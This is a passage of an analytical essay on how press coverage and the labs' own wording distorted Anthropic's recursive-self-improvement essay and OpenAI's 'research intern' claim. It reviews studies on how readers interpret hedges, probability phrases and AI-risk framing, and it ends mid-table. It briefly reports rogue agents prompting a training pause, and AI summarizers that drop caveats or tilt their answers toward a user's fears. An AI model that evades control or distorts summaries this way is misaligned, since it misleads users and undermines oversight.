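Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development," but it didn't ask anyone to stop in June 2026. The company said it would research how labs could verify that their competitors had stopped. If such verification systems existed and other leading developers verifiably slowed down, it expected to do the same.

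Clark explained the idea on CNN by comparing AI development to a car. "All I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal," he said, adding that "at some point in the future we might want that option." Having a way to slow AI development is different from slowing it now. Bloomberg's "pause button" keeps that distinction, as does Isidore's opening, which says that the industry needs to build a brake pedal. Engadget's "proposes a global slowdown," Fortune's "urges a global pause" and 6abc's "global freeze" all suggest that Anthropic wanted to slow or stop development immediately.

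Fortune's headline and opening described Anthropic as urging a pause, and only the fourth paragraph gave the company's condition that several leading labs in several countries would have to stop together. The Nightly's headline, *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*, also omitted a qualification that appears in the text, which quotes Anthropic saying "We are not there yet." Scientific American began with the careful wording that AI companies "should be ready to slow down," but later referred to "the call for a pause."

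PYMNTS fitted the main condition into a ten-word headline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also kept it, with a headline about coordination that would allow a pause if risks grew. Lack of space in headlines therefore can't fully explain the stronger versions. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) was milder, saying the world "might benefit from a slowdown" if global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

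The stronger reading has some basis in the essay. Anthropic writes that if it were possible to slow AI development effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing." Here "that" could refer to slowing down or to being *able* to slow down. The Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, took it to mean the ability. But the sentence also says that slowing down would give society more time to deal with AI, which fits better with approval of a slowdown itself. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause and so had a reason to welcome a powerful ally, described the essay as a "public plea for a pause" in *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*.

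The two readings are compatible if Anthropic would favor slowing down provided all the leading labs verifiably did the same, and is for now asking for the means to make that possible. In that case, "urges a global pause" presents conditional support for a slowdown as a request to pause now.

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute did call for a pause in 2023, when, as Thomson recalls, it asked AI developers to stop for at least six months. Anthropic, by contrast, gave no start date or length. It wrote that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not specify any of them. Scientific American's subheading nevertheless included a trigger, describing a coordinated slowdown "if models begin building their own successors."

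Some critics think the conditions make the offer worthless. Giansiracusa told Scientific American there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because rivals such as Elon Musk would never agree to one. If he's right, Anthropic can promise to join a global pause without ever having to pause. Engadget made the offer look even less realistic by writing that it would require all AI companies worldwide to take part. Anthropic had named only well-resourced labs "at or near the frontier," a much smaller group that still includes competitors in several countries.

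Anthropic replies that stopping alone would do little except change which company leads. It did commit to work on verification, hold talks with policymakers and other labs, and publish the results. These promises are much weaker than a pause, but people can check whether Anthropic keeps them. In September, the company did pause some of its own training in response to specific incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That pause was much narrower than the global slowdown that the June headlines described.

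### How wording changes within the essay

Like the press coverage, the most prominent parts of Anthropic's essay leave out qualifications, so someone who reads only those parts will get stronger claims than someone who reads the whole essay.

The title, *When AI builds itself*, can mean "in the event that AI builds itself," but it more naturally suggests that AI will. The subtitle refers to "our progress toward recursive self-improvement." Anthropic doesn't mention until the second paragraph that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

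The clearest change is in a sentence about code quality, which Anthropic repeats in large type as a pull quote. In the body, the company says its staff don't fully agree, but that "many believe" Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is "roughly at parity today." The pull quote omits both the disagreement and "many believe," so it presents a common opinion among employees as fact. It also changes Anthropic's expectation for the coming year from "better" to "strictly better," which to a programmer or mathematician can mean better in some ways and worse in none. However, it also changes "worse" to "somewhat worse," which makes the improvement look smaller.

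A later passage predicts that people will "stop writing code entirely" once Claude's code is as good as human code, which it treats as still to come. If the many employees who say Claude's code is already about as good are right, that point should be close. The prediction is unhedged, even though people might keep writing some code for other reasons, such as wanting to understand a system they are responsible for.

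Anthropic also says that the length of tasks AI systems can "reliably complete on their own" has been doubling roughly every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. According to a footnote, the underlying measure, from METR, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which few people would call reliable. Anthropic adds that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. That supports the claim about how fast AI is improving, but not the description of 12-hour tasks as ones Claude can reliably do.

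Similarly, the flat statement "Claude writes code that works" appears next to a success rate of 76% on the most open-ended tasks. A Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the user didn't have to correct anything. In the other 24%, the code may have worked only after a correction, or not at all. PYMNTS reported the 76% accurately.

These changes are small, and a reader can spot them from the essay alone. But they make it harder to blame the press for the stronger headlines. A hurried journalist who quoted the title, the introduction and the large type word for word would still miss several of Anthropic's qualifications.

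### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's September 2026 report raises a different problem, because its main claim uses the familiar word "intern" in an unfamiliar sense. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined in the same announcement as a system that only has to handle well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI both set the goal and judged that it had been met.

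Engadget's headline, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, makes about as strong a claim as its source and attributes the judgment to OpenAI. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, is stronger because it presents that judgment as fact. But eWeek's article was more careful than Engadget's about what the agents' workdays measure.

Even Engadget's accurate headline could mislead someone who doesn't know OpenAI's definition. People expect a human intern to learn on the job, ask for help when something seems wrong, and perhaps become a researcher one day. The definition requires none of this. On the Cardiff scale, the headline would not count as exaggerated, because Engadget didn't strengthen the claim.

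Fortune's story reported OpenAI's measure of agents' "effort" as a measure of their "output." The Rundown AI covered OpenAI's November update under the headline *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*. The headline left out that this was the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and that agents finished only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Neither change removed a "could" or "may," so a reader checking for lost hedges wouldn't notice them.

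### The dispute over motive

On June 1, Anthropic confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. It published the essay three days later, according to the Miami Herald, shortly after a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. Nolan reported that the timing led some observers to suspect Anthropic was trying to stir up hype. Critics call this "doom marketing," according to Bloomberg Government, or promoting products by making them sound dangerously good.

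Critics had already questioned Anthropic's motives two months before the essay, when the company declined to release its Mythos model to the public, saying that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Engadget reports that critics saw this as a way to promote the model, or to hide that Anthropic only wanted to sell it to the biggest companies. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train." Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was sincere about slowing down and thought that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to "keep going full speed ahead."

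Others suspect that Anthropic wants regulation that would hold back its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda," which the company denies. When Amodei proposed on June 10 letting the government block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face both accusations again.

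Critics also bring up the safety pledge that Anthropic weakened in February. The longer Bloomberg story reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while others continued. That fits the essay's argument that a pause has to be collective, but Anthropic was still calling for a way to slow AI development soon after weakening its own commitment to pause.

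Anthropic says it wants people to know what is coming. Clark told Euronews that RSI was a topic "the world should be talking more about." In March, Anthropic had set up the Anthropic Institute, the research division that produced the essay, with the stated role of telling the world what the company learns about the challenges of advanced AI. In a June essay of his own, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly backed policies that "preserve optionality" or give the world more insight into AI. Asking for the option to pause is consistent with that. Anthropic didn't answer Scientific American's questions about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do.

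In November, shortly before the IPO, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

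This complaint is almost the reverse of Riedl's. If talk of RSI is only hype, Anthropic isn't close to building anything it would need to warn people about, but if the company really is racing toward RSI, its warning may be accurate and the problem is its behavior. Both sets of critics distrust Anthropic and can point to the same share sale and broken pledge, but they draw different conclusions about its technology.

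The timing is also weaker evidence about motive than it looks, because a sincerely worried company might publish the same essay just before a share sale. Suppose a worried company would do this 60% of the time and a cynical one 80% of the time. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of cynicism at about 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)). A company can also have both motives, and its staff may disagree about which matters more.

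Proof of a cynical motive wouldn't show that the claims were false. Whether Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code doesn't depend on what Anthropic hoped to gain by saying so. Motive is also an unreliable guide to the direction of any error, since Anthropic has a reason to overstate Claude's abilities to investors and a reason to understate them to stay below its safety thresholds.

Motive still helps readers decide what to check. A company with shares to sell has a reason to put an impressive number in the introduction and its qualification in a footnote, so readers should look at the footnotes. It may also choose favorable measurements, which is harder to detect from outside. Even with Anthropic's redactions, METR's October assessment, which drew on internal data, is much better evidence about whether progress has sped up than the date of a stock filing.

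## How readers interpret headlines and hedges

One headline about Anthropic's essay changed "could" to "will," which matters only if readers notice the difference. Psychologists have tested how people read verbs, headlines, probability words and statements of uncertainty, mostly using news about health, crime and climate. None of these experiments used claims about AI, so everything below about how people might read claims of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is inferred from how they read about other subjects.

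### Verbs that readers tell apart

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing caused another. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes one of these, in which 71 people recruited online gave headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" at least 75 points out of 100. They gave about 50 to headlines that used "is linked to" or "is associated with," although style guides for science writers treat "linked" as the stronger claim. People with more science education gave similar ratings.

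Further experiments added words such as "can" and "might." People rated "can make" as weaker than "makes" but stronger than everything else. They treated "may," "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and rated them no stronger than "associated with." Adams and colleagues conclude that readers sort causal claims into three groups: claims that one thing causes another, claims that it can, and everything weaker.

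If people read forecasts in the same way, most readers of the June headlines would take CNN's "may soon" and Axios's "could soon" to mean the same thing, while the "will" in the headline on KRDO's site would seem clearly stronger. But "will" wasn't among the reported test words, and a causal claim isn't a forecast. The experiments also don't show what probability readers attach to "could," which fits a 5% chance as well as a 90% one.

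Anthropic's sentence that RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" has a second ambiguity. A reader could take it to mean that RSI will arrive and only the timing is uncertain, just as someone told that a train could come sooner than expected will assume that a train is coming. Anthropic rules out this reading in the first half of the sentence, where it writes that RSI is "not inevitable," but a reader who sees only the second half will miss this.

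People fill in what a sentence leaves open. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) showed this with invented terms, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read statements such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and had to choose which caused the other. They chose the second term in 77% of answers. In another study, where the statements mentioned a higher or lower risk or probability of the second thing, 82% to 94% of answers named the first term as the cause, depending on the wording.

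Both studies required people to pick a cause, so the percentages don't measure how many would have thought of one unprompted. A third study, of 100 people, added the option that some other factor explained the connection. For plain "associated with," a small majority took that option, but 47% chose a direct cause. For statements about risk or probability, people still typically thought the first thing caused the second.

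Specialists also see causal hints in cautious wording. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, three reviewers rated the phrases that leading medical journals used to link a possible cause to an outcome. They judged that only 13.8% of these phrases carried no causal implication.

Readers are even more likely to interpret a finding as causal when it comes with an explanation. In *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, Myint, Leek and Jager (2018) tested this with a quiz question in an online data analysis course. Students read about a study that found a relationship between smoking and lung cancer, then identified the type of analysis. A random half also read that cigarette smoke contains known carcinogens. Among 5,088 students given the same four answer choices, 31.8% of those who saw the explanation wrongly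 called the analysis causal, compared with 16.6% of the others. The gap was slightly larger when the course ran again. Myint and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller for a less familiar example, since smoking does cause lung cancer.

The labs often present a figure together with an explanation for it. Anthropic reports its eightfold rise in merged code alongside the fact that Claude now writes most of that code, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude has made the engineers eight times as productive. That conclusion is partly right about the cause, because Claude almost certainly did produce much of the increase in code. A more careful causal verb therefore wouldn't do much to stop readers from treating the rise in code as an equal rise in productivity.

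Wording can also matter far less than what people already believe. *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism* (Downs, Drummond Otten and Anglin, 2026) showed 1,957 Americans one of three versions of a claim connecting the painkiller with autism and asked whether it was true. About 18% accepted the claim when it used "causes," compared with 22% for either "increases risk" or "link," differences small enough to be chance. Political party made a much bigger difference. Among those who saw "increases risk," 7% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans accepted the claim.

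College graduates did seem to respond to the verb. Among them, 13% accepted the claim when it said "causes" and 21% when it said "increases risk." People without a degree showed no such gap. These findings are compatible with the Cardiff result, because Adams and colleagues asked what a headline meant, while Downs and colleagues asked whether a claim was true. A reader can understand that "causes" is stronger than "link" and still believe both claims or neither.

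About 90% of the people in the Tylenol study had already heard the claim. RSI is newer to most of the public, so readers have fewer settled opinions and the wording may influence them more. That could change quickly if views of AI companies come to follow party lines.

### Accurate articles under misleading headlines

A headline can also affect people who read the whole article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people articles whose headlines stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen over the past decade. A headline about the rise made people worse at remembering the article's details, but they still predicted that burglaries would fall the next year.

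Opinion articles produced a different result. When a piece on genetically modified food had a headline about health risks, readers expected the food to do more harm than the article's evidence justified. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers people toward one interpretation as they read, and that they then have trouble revising their first impression.

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes a second experiment, in which 47 students read made-up crime reports. Each report had a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, the culprit or the prosecutor, but the headline and first paragraph sometimes referred to a different person. The students generally felt more positive about victims and prosecutors than about culprits, but the headline still affected how they felt about the person pictured. With so few students, the size of the effect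 is uncertain.

News about RSI is probably more like the food article than the burglary one. Readers can use the ten-year trend in the burglary article to correct its misleading headline, but no statistic in a news story can settle when AI will build its own successor. The Ecker study suggests that someone who saw Fortune's headline about a global pause might remember Anthropic as asking everyone to stop, even after reading the company's conditions further down.

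The same could happen with Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028, which Axios published in May 2026 under the headline "Intelligence explosion." Clark explained that term as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed, but his forecast was about whether an AI system could make a better version of itself without help. He didn't specify how long the work would take or how much better the new version would be, so a system that needed a year to produce a slightly better successor would fulfill the forecast without an intelligence explosion. Readers who connect the headline with the forecast may remember Clark as predicting an intelligence explosion by 2028.

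### What people take "likely" to mean

Axios reported Clark's forecast as a "60%+ chance" that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. It then quoted Clark as saying it was "more likely than not" that people would be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so.

The forecasts "more likely than not" and "60%+" differ slightly. The first means any probability above 50%, so it includes 55%, which the second excludes. The forecasts also cover different events, because an AI system could train its successor from start to finish and end up with a worse model.

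The best evidence on how people read such phrases comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely," for example, means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it.

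The table shows how many people gave a low and a high value that both fell within the panel's definition. One group of 65 had no guide to the definitions, and another group of 67 could look them up at any time.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Within the definition, without a guide | Within the definition, with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
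| More likely than not | Over 50% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

The test was strict enough to fail someone who took "very likely" to mean between 85% and 99%, which is nearly right. But people's best estimates were often outside the definitions too. They read "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely than the panel intended. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) put the public's average reading of "very unlikely" at 41%.

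The test itself may cause some of this pull toward the middle. A reader who misjudges "very unlikely" has far more room to guess too high than too low, so even random errors would raise the average. Budescu and colleagues had also rewritten four of the sentences to use each main phrase equally often, which produced hard-to-follow wording such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue."

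Still, the pattern held up in a much larger study. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu, the lead researcher, reports almost 11,000 valid responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), and says that every sample read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

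The study also tested whether putting numbers in the sentence helped people interpret the phrases. Half of the people in the comparison saw the phrases with a separate translation table, as in the panel's reports, and the other half saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)." According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the panel did, rising to 40% with the numbers. The numbers also made answers less spread out and more alike across languages. But most people still gave an answer inconsistent with the number in front of them, and one of the researchers thought their opinions about climate change had influenced their reading.

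People in the 2009 study understood Clark's phrase, "more likely than not", better than the others. Even so, 57% of those without a guide gave a range that reached below 50%, so they thought the phrase could describe something less likely than not. Some of Clark's readers probably took it the same way. The "60%+" in Axios's summary prevents that misreading and, judging by the climate evidence, should make people's interpretations more alike.

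A figure like Clark's "60%+" leaves room for other mistakes. Readers can easily drop the plus sign and take a minimum for an exact estimate. Translating the number back into words is also ambiguous, because on the IPCC's scale 60% counts as "about as likely as not" while 70% counts as "likely," and Clark's range includes both. A reporter could just as accurately describe the forecast as up to a 40% chance that AI won't be able to do this by the end of 2028, but Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem suggests that this wording might leave a different impression.

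The date can mislead people as well. A 60% chance by the end of 2028 isn't a 60% chance in 2028, or a prediction that RSI will arrive that year. Suppose the chance were the same in each of the 32 months from the start of May 2026 to the deadline. The chance of it happening in the first 12 months would then be

1 − 0.4^(12/32) ≈ 29%

where 0.4 is the chance that it doesn't happen by the deadline. Clark expects AI progress to accelerate, so he would presumably put the early chance lower and the later chance higher.

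People who repeat a percentage can drop the condition attached to it, even when they are writing about exaggeration. Fradera wrote that 81% of news articles had exaggerated the findings of correlational studies. In the Cardiff data, that was the rate only among stories that followed an exaggerated press release, and the rate among all stories was about 40%. Similarly, "a 60% chance by the end of 2028" could be repeated as "a 60% chance."

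Anthropic's phrase "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" contains no number. People may therefore disagree about what it means even more than they do about "likely," which at least suggests a probability above one half. Even with a percentage, nobody could check whether the forecast had come true unless Anthropic also specified which institutions it meant and what would count as being prepared.

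### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A lab might avoid numbers and ranges because it fears that admitting uncertainty will make people trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, on topics such as immigration and global warming. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants saw a figure on its own, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the true figure could be higher or lower.

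People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source. Verbal statements caused most of that drop and numerical ranges caused little, possibly because a range limits how wrong the figure could be, while "could be higher or lower" lets readers imagine a very large error.

These experiments tested figures like METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. Publishing that estimate with a numerical range should reduce trust in METR only a little. Anthropic qualified its eightfold figure in words, without a range, so its warning might reduce trust slightly more, though readers might also credit the company for volunteering it.

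The 2020 experiments apply less well to Clark's forecast. They concerned uncertainty about facts that someone could in principle measure now, such as how many people are unemployed. Clark's "60%+" is an estimate of the chance of a future event rather than a range around a measurement. A range such as 60% to 75% would show how unsure he was about that estimate, but the experiments don't show how people would respond to it.

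Besides supporting trust, a caveat should prevent misunderstanding, since readers may misunderstand even a source they fully trust. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared two ways of preventing this in an experiment with 1,105 US adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. According to Silicon Canals, each person received one of 28 real social science abstracts that used causal language about correlational data. Some read the original, some read a version with the causal wording removed, and others read the original with a short note explaining that the study couldn't establish cause and effect on its own.

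When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, both the note and the rewording reduced agreement. The effects were similar in size, with coefficients of −0.4 for the note and −0.3 for the rewording and overlapping confidence intervals, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). But the average answer was still on the "agree" side of the scale.

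The two methods had different effects on how people summarized the study in their own words. Of those who had read the original abstract, 71.3% wrote a causal summary. The note lowered this to 64.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the rewording lowered it to 49.6%. Even though the reworded abstract made no causal claim, about half of its readers still wrote a causal summary. Neither method clearly changed what people believed about the world, such as whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome.

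This suggests that a caveat on the labs' figures may help people judge a claim without changing how they repeat it. A reader who saw Anthropic's warning beside the eightfold figure might agree, if asked, that engineers aren't really eight times as productive, but still tell a colleague that Claude has made them eight times faster. Reporters may also drop the warning, as health journalists did with more than half of the caveats in press releases. Wording such as "merged eight times as many lines of code" makes clear that the figure is about code, even if the caveat is left out.

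AI systems can also drop caveats when they summarize research. Isch and colleagues had five models each summarize 100 articles. When the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, the summaries made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When the prompt asked for caution, the rate fell to an average of 5%. *Narrative License*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, adds that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the attitudes of the person asking. Someone who already fears AI and asks a chatbot for a simple explanation of Anthropic's essay could therefore get a more alarming version than the company wrote.

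## How framing changes public opinion about AI risk

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment that tests how different descriptions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) change people's opinions. But they have tested other variations in how AI is described, and those results are more relevant to the labs' announcements than studies of health headlines or climate reports.

Some of these experiments cover subjects only distantly related to RSI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental impact. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used news articles, social media posts and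 57 interviews with AI professionals to map competing ways of talking about AI. One of the main disputes they found was whether to slow AI down or speed it up, but mapping these frames can't show which ones change people's minds.

### Human-like language

OpenAI calls one of its systems an "intern," and Anthropic writes about AI that "builds itself." Critics worry that language like this makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

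Hou and colleagues asked participants questions about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Each person was randomly given one of five sets. Two sets were about large language models, and two were about recommendation systems, which pick what people see on sites such as Netflix. Within each pair, the content was the same, but only one version described the systems in human-like terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." The fifth set, "Doomsday," consisted of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

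The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there isn't. Bayes factors can also provide evidence that there is *no* effect, which ordinary significance tests can't do.

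Human-like language made very little difference. With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The results for language models alone were less clear: the evidence favored no effect on seven measures but was inconclusive on the one about losing control of AI, which is the closest to recursive self-improvement.

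After reading the Doomsday articles, people thought less well of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Some of the drop in confidence may have come from the questions themselves, because participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues didn't compare this change with the change among people who read the other articles. Even the Doomsday articles had no clear effect on people's fear of losing control, although only 97 people read them.

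Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text says may matter more than its style. Some of their edits only named the people behind the technology, for example by saying that companies use recommendation systems to predict what users want, instead of saying that the systems predict it. A lab could make the same kind of edit by replacing "when AI builds itself" with "when we use AI to build our next model." The results suggest that this would do little to change whom readers hold responsible, at least right after reading. The word "intern" is different because it also gives readers an idea, possibly a wrong one, of what the system can do. Repeated exposure over years could also have effects that a single reading session can't detect.

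### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of the labs often argue that talk of AI escaping human control draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ mainly in content.

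Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. But in the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none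 of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four apparent findings on average.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to. So someone who reads a frightening headline about RSI will probably worry a little more about catastrophe without worrying less about bias or lost jobs. However, the control group saw nothing, so the experiments can't show what would happen if a lab replaced a frightening headline with a more careful one about the same facts.

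The experiments also measured only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that they don't show whether catastrophic narratives affect funding or regulators' attention. Survey participants can worry about several risks at once, but a politician with time for one AI bill has to choose which risks to address.

### Messages that worry people and messages that move them

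A message can make people more worried without leading them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

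When Trippenbach and colleagues compared six kinds of messages, those about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because the comparison only shows how messages did relative to each other, and the one that comes last can still raise concern and be fairly persuasive. The method also relies on what people say would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilize the public, so they have a reason to find out what works, but they also argue at length that existential-risk messages don't work.

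One proposed explanation is that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so they may not grasp how quickly AI could advance if each system helped build a better one. That seems plausible, but the test compared themes and didn't measure whether people understood exponential growth.

An earlier, informal survey by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, suggests that appeals to authority don't help much either. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates of the danger. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including one about speed, did best. If the same is true for RSI, a lab's evidence that AI is speeding up research might persuade people more than its leaders' statements that they are worried.

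Fear of AI doesn't necessarily make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended the day before Anthropic published its essay. 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since someone can care about AI and still put two other issues ahead of it.

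### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported shift in opinion comes from a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of advanced AI. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

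For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

The average answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a 20-point increase if each range counts as its midpoint, which overstates how much more worried the typical attendee became.

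A median can jump like this when only a few people change their answers. If five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, is 50% and the average is 54%. If one person then moves from 50% to 70%, the median jumps to 70% while the average rises only to 58%. At Harvard, 29 people raised their answers and six lowered them, so there was a real shift. The six-point rise in the average describes it better than the 20-point rise in the median.

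Newcomers to the subject changed their answers the most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterward and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one, but two people are too few to show a trend.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about human extinction, and their starting views reflect that. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in a 2024 survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, a tenth of the audience's starting estimate, but the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded.

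Self-selection affects the size of the shift as well as the starting point. People who didn't attend might be less open to Soares's argument, and so less likely to change their minds. But more than 80% of the people surveyed already knew at least a moderate amount about the subject, so an audience of newcomers might have moved further. The survey can't show which effect is larger.

Only 89 of roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, and 40 others answered beforehand but not afterward. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second survey, the real shift was smaller. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for high ones, though the survey was anonymous. The event had no comparison group and no later follow-up survey to check whether the change lasted. Hearing an hour of argument and counterargument is also very different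 from reading a headline, so the event provides little evidence about how much a lab's choice of words matters.

### What question wording does

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and found majority support for every kind of federal AI oversight it asked about. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

The two questions differed in policy and alternatives as well as framing, according to the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The 59% supported letting government experts test AI models for national security risks, and their question included critics' warning that this could slow American AI development. The 78% supported making companies adopt safety measures against dangers such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The only other choice was "no regulation," with no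 argument in its favor. Majorities supported oversight in both questions, but the 19-point gap doesn't measure how much wording alone changes opinion.

Three questions about regulation show how much depends on the alternative:

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | 14% |
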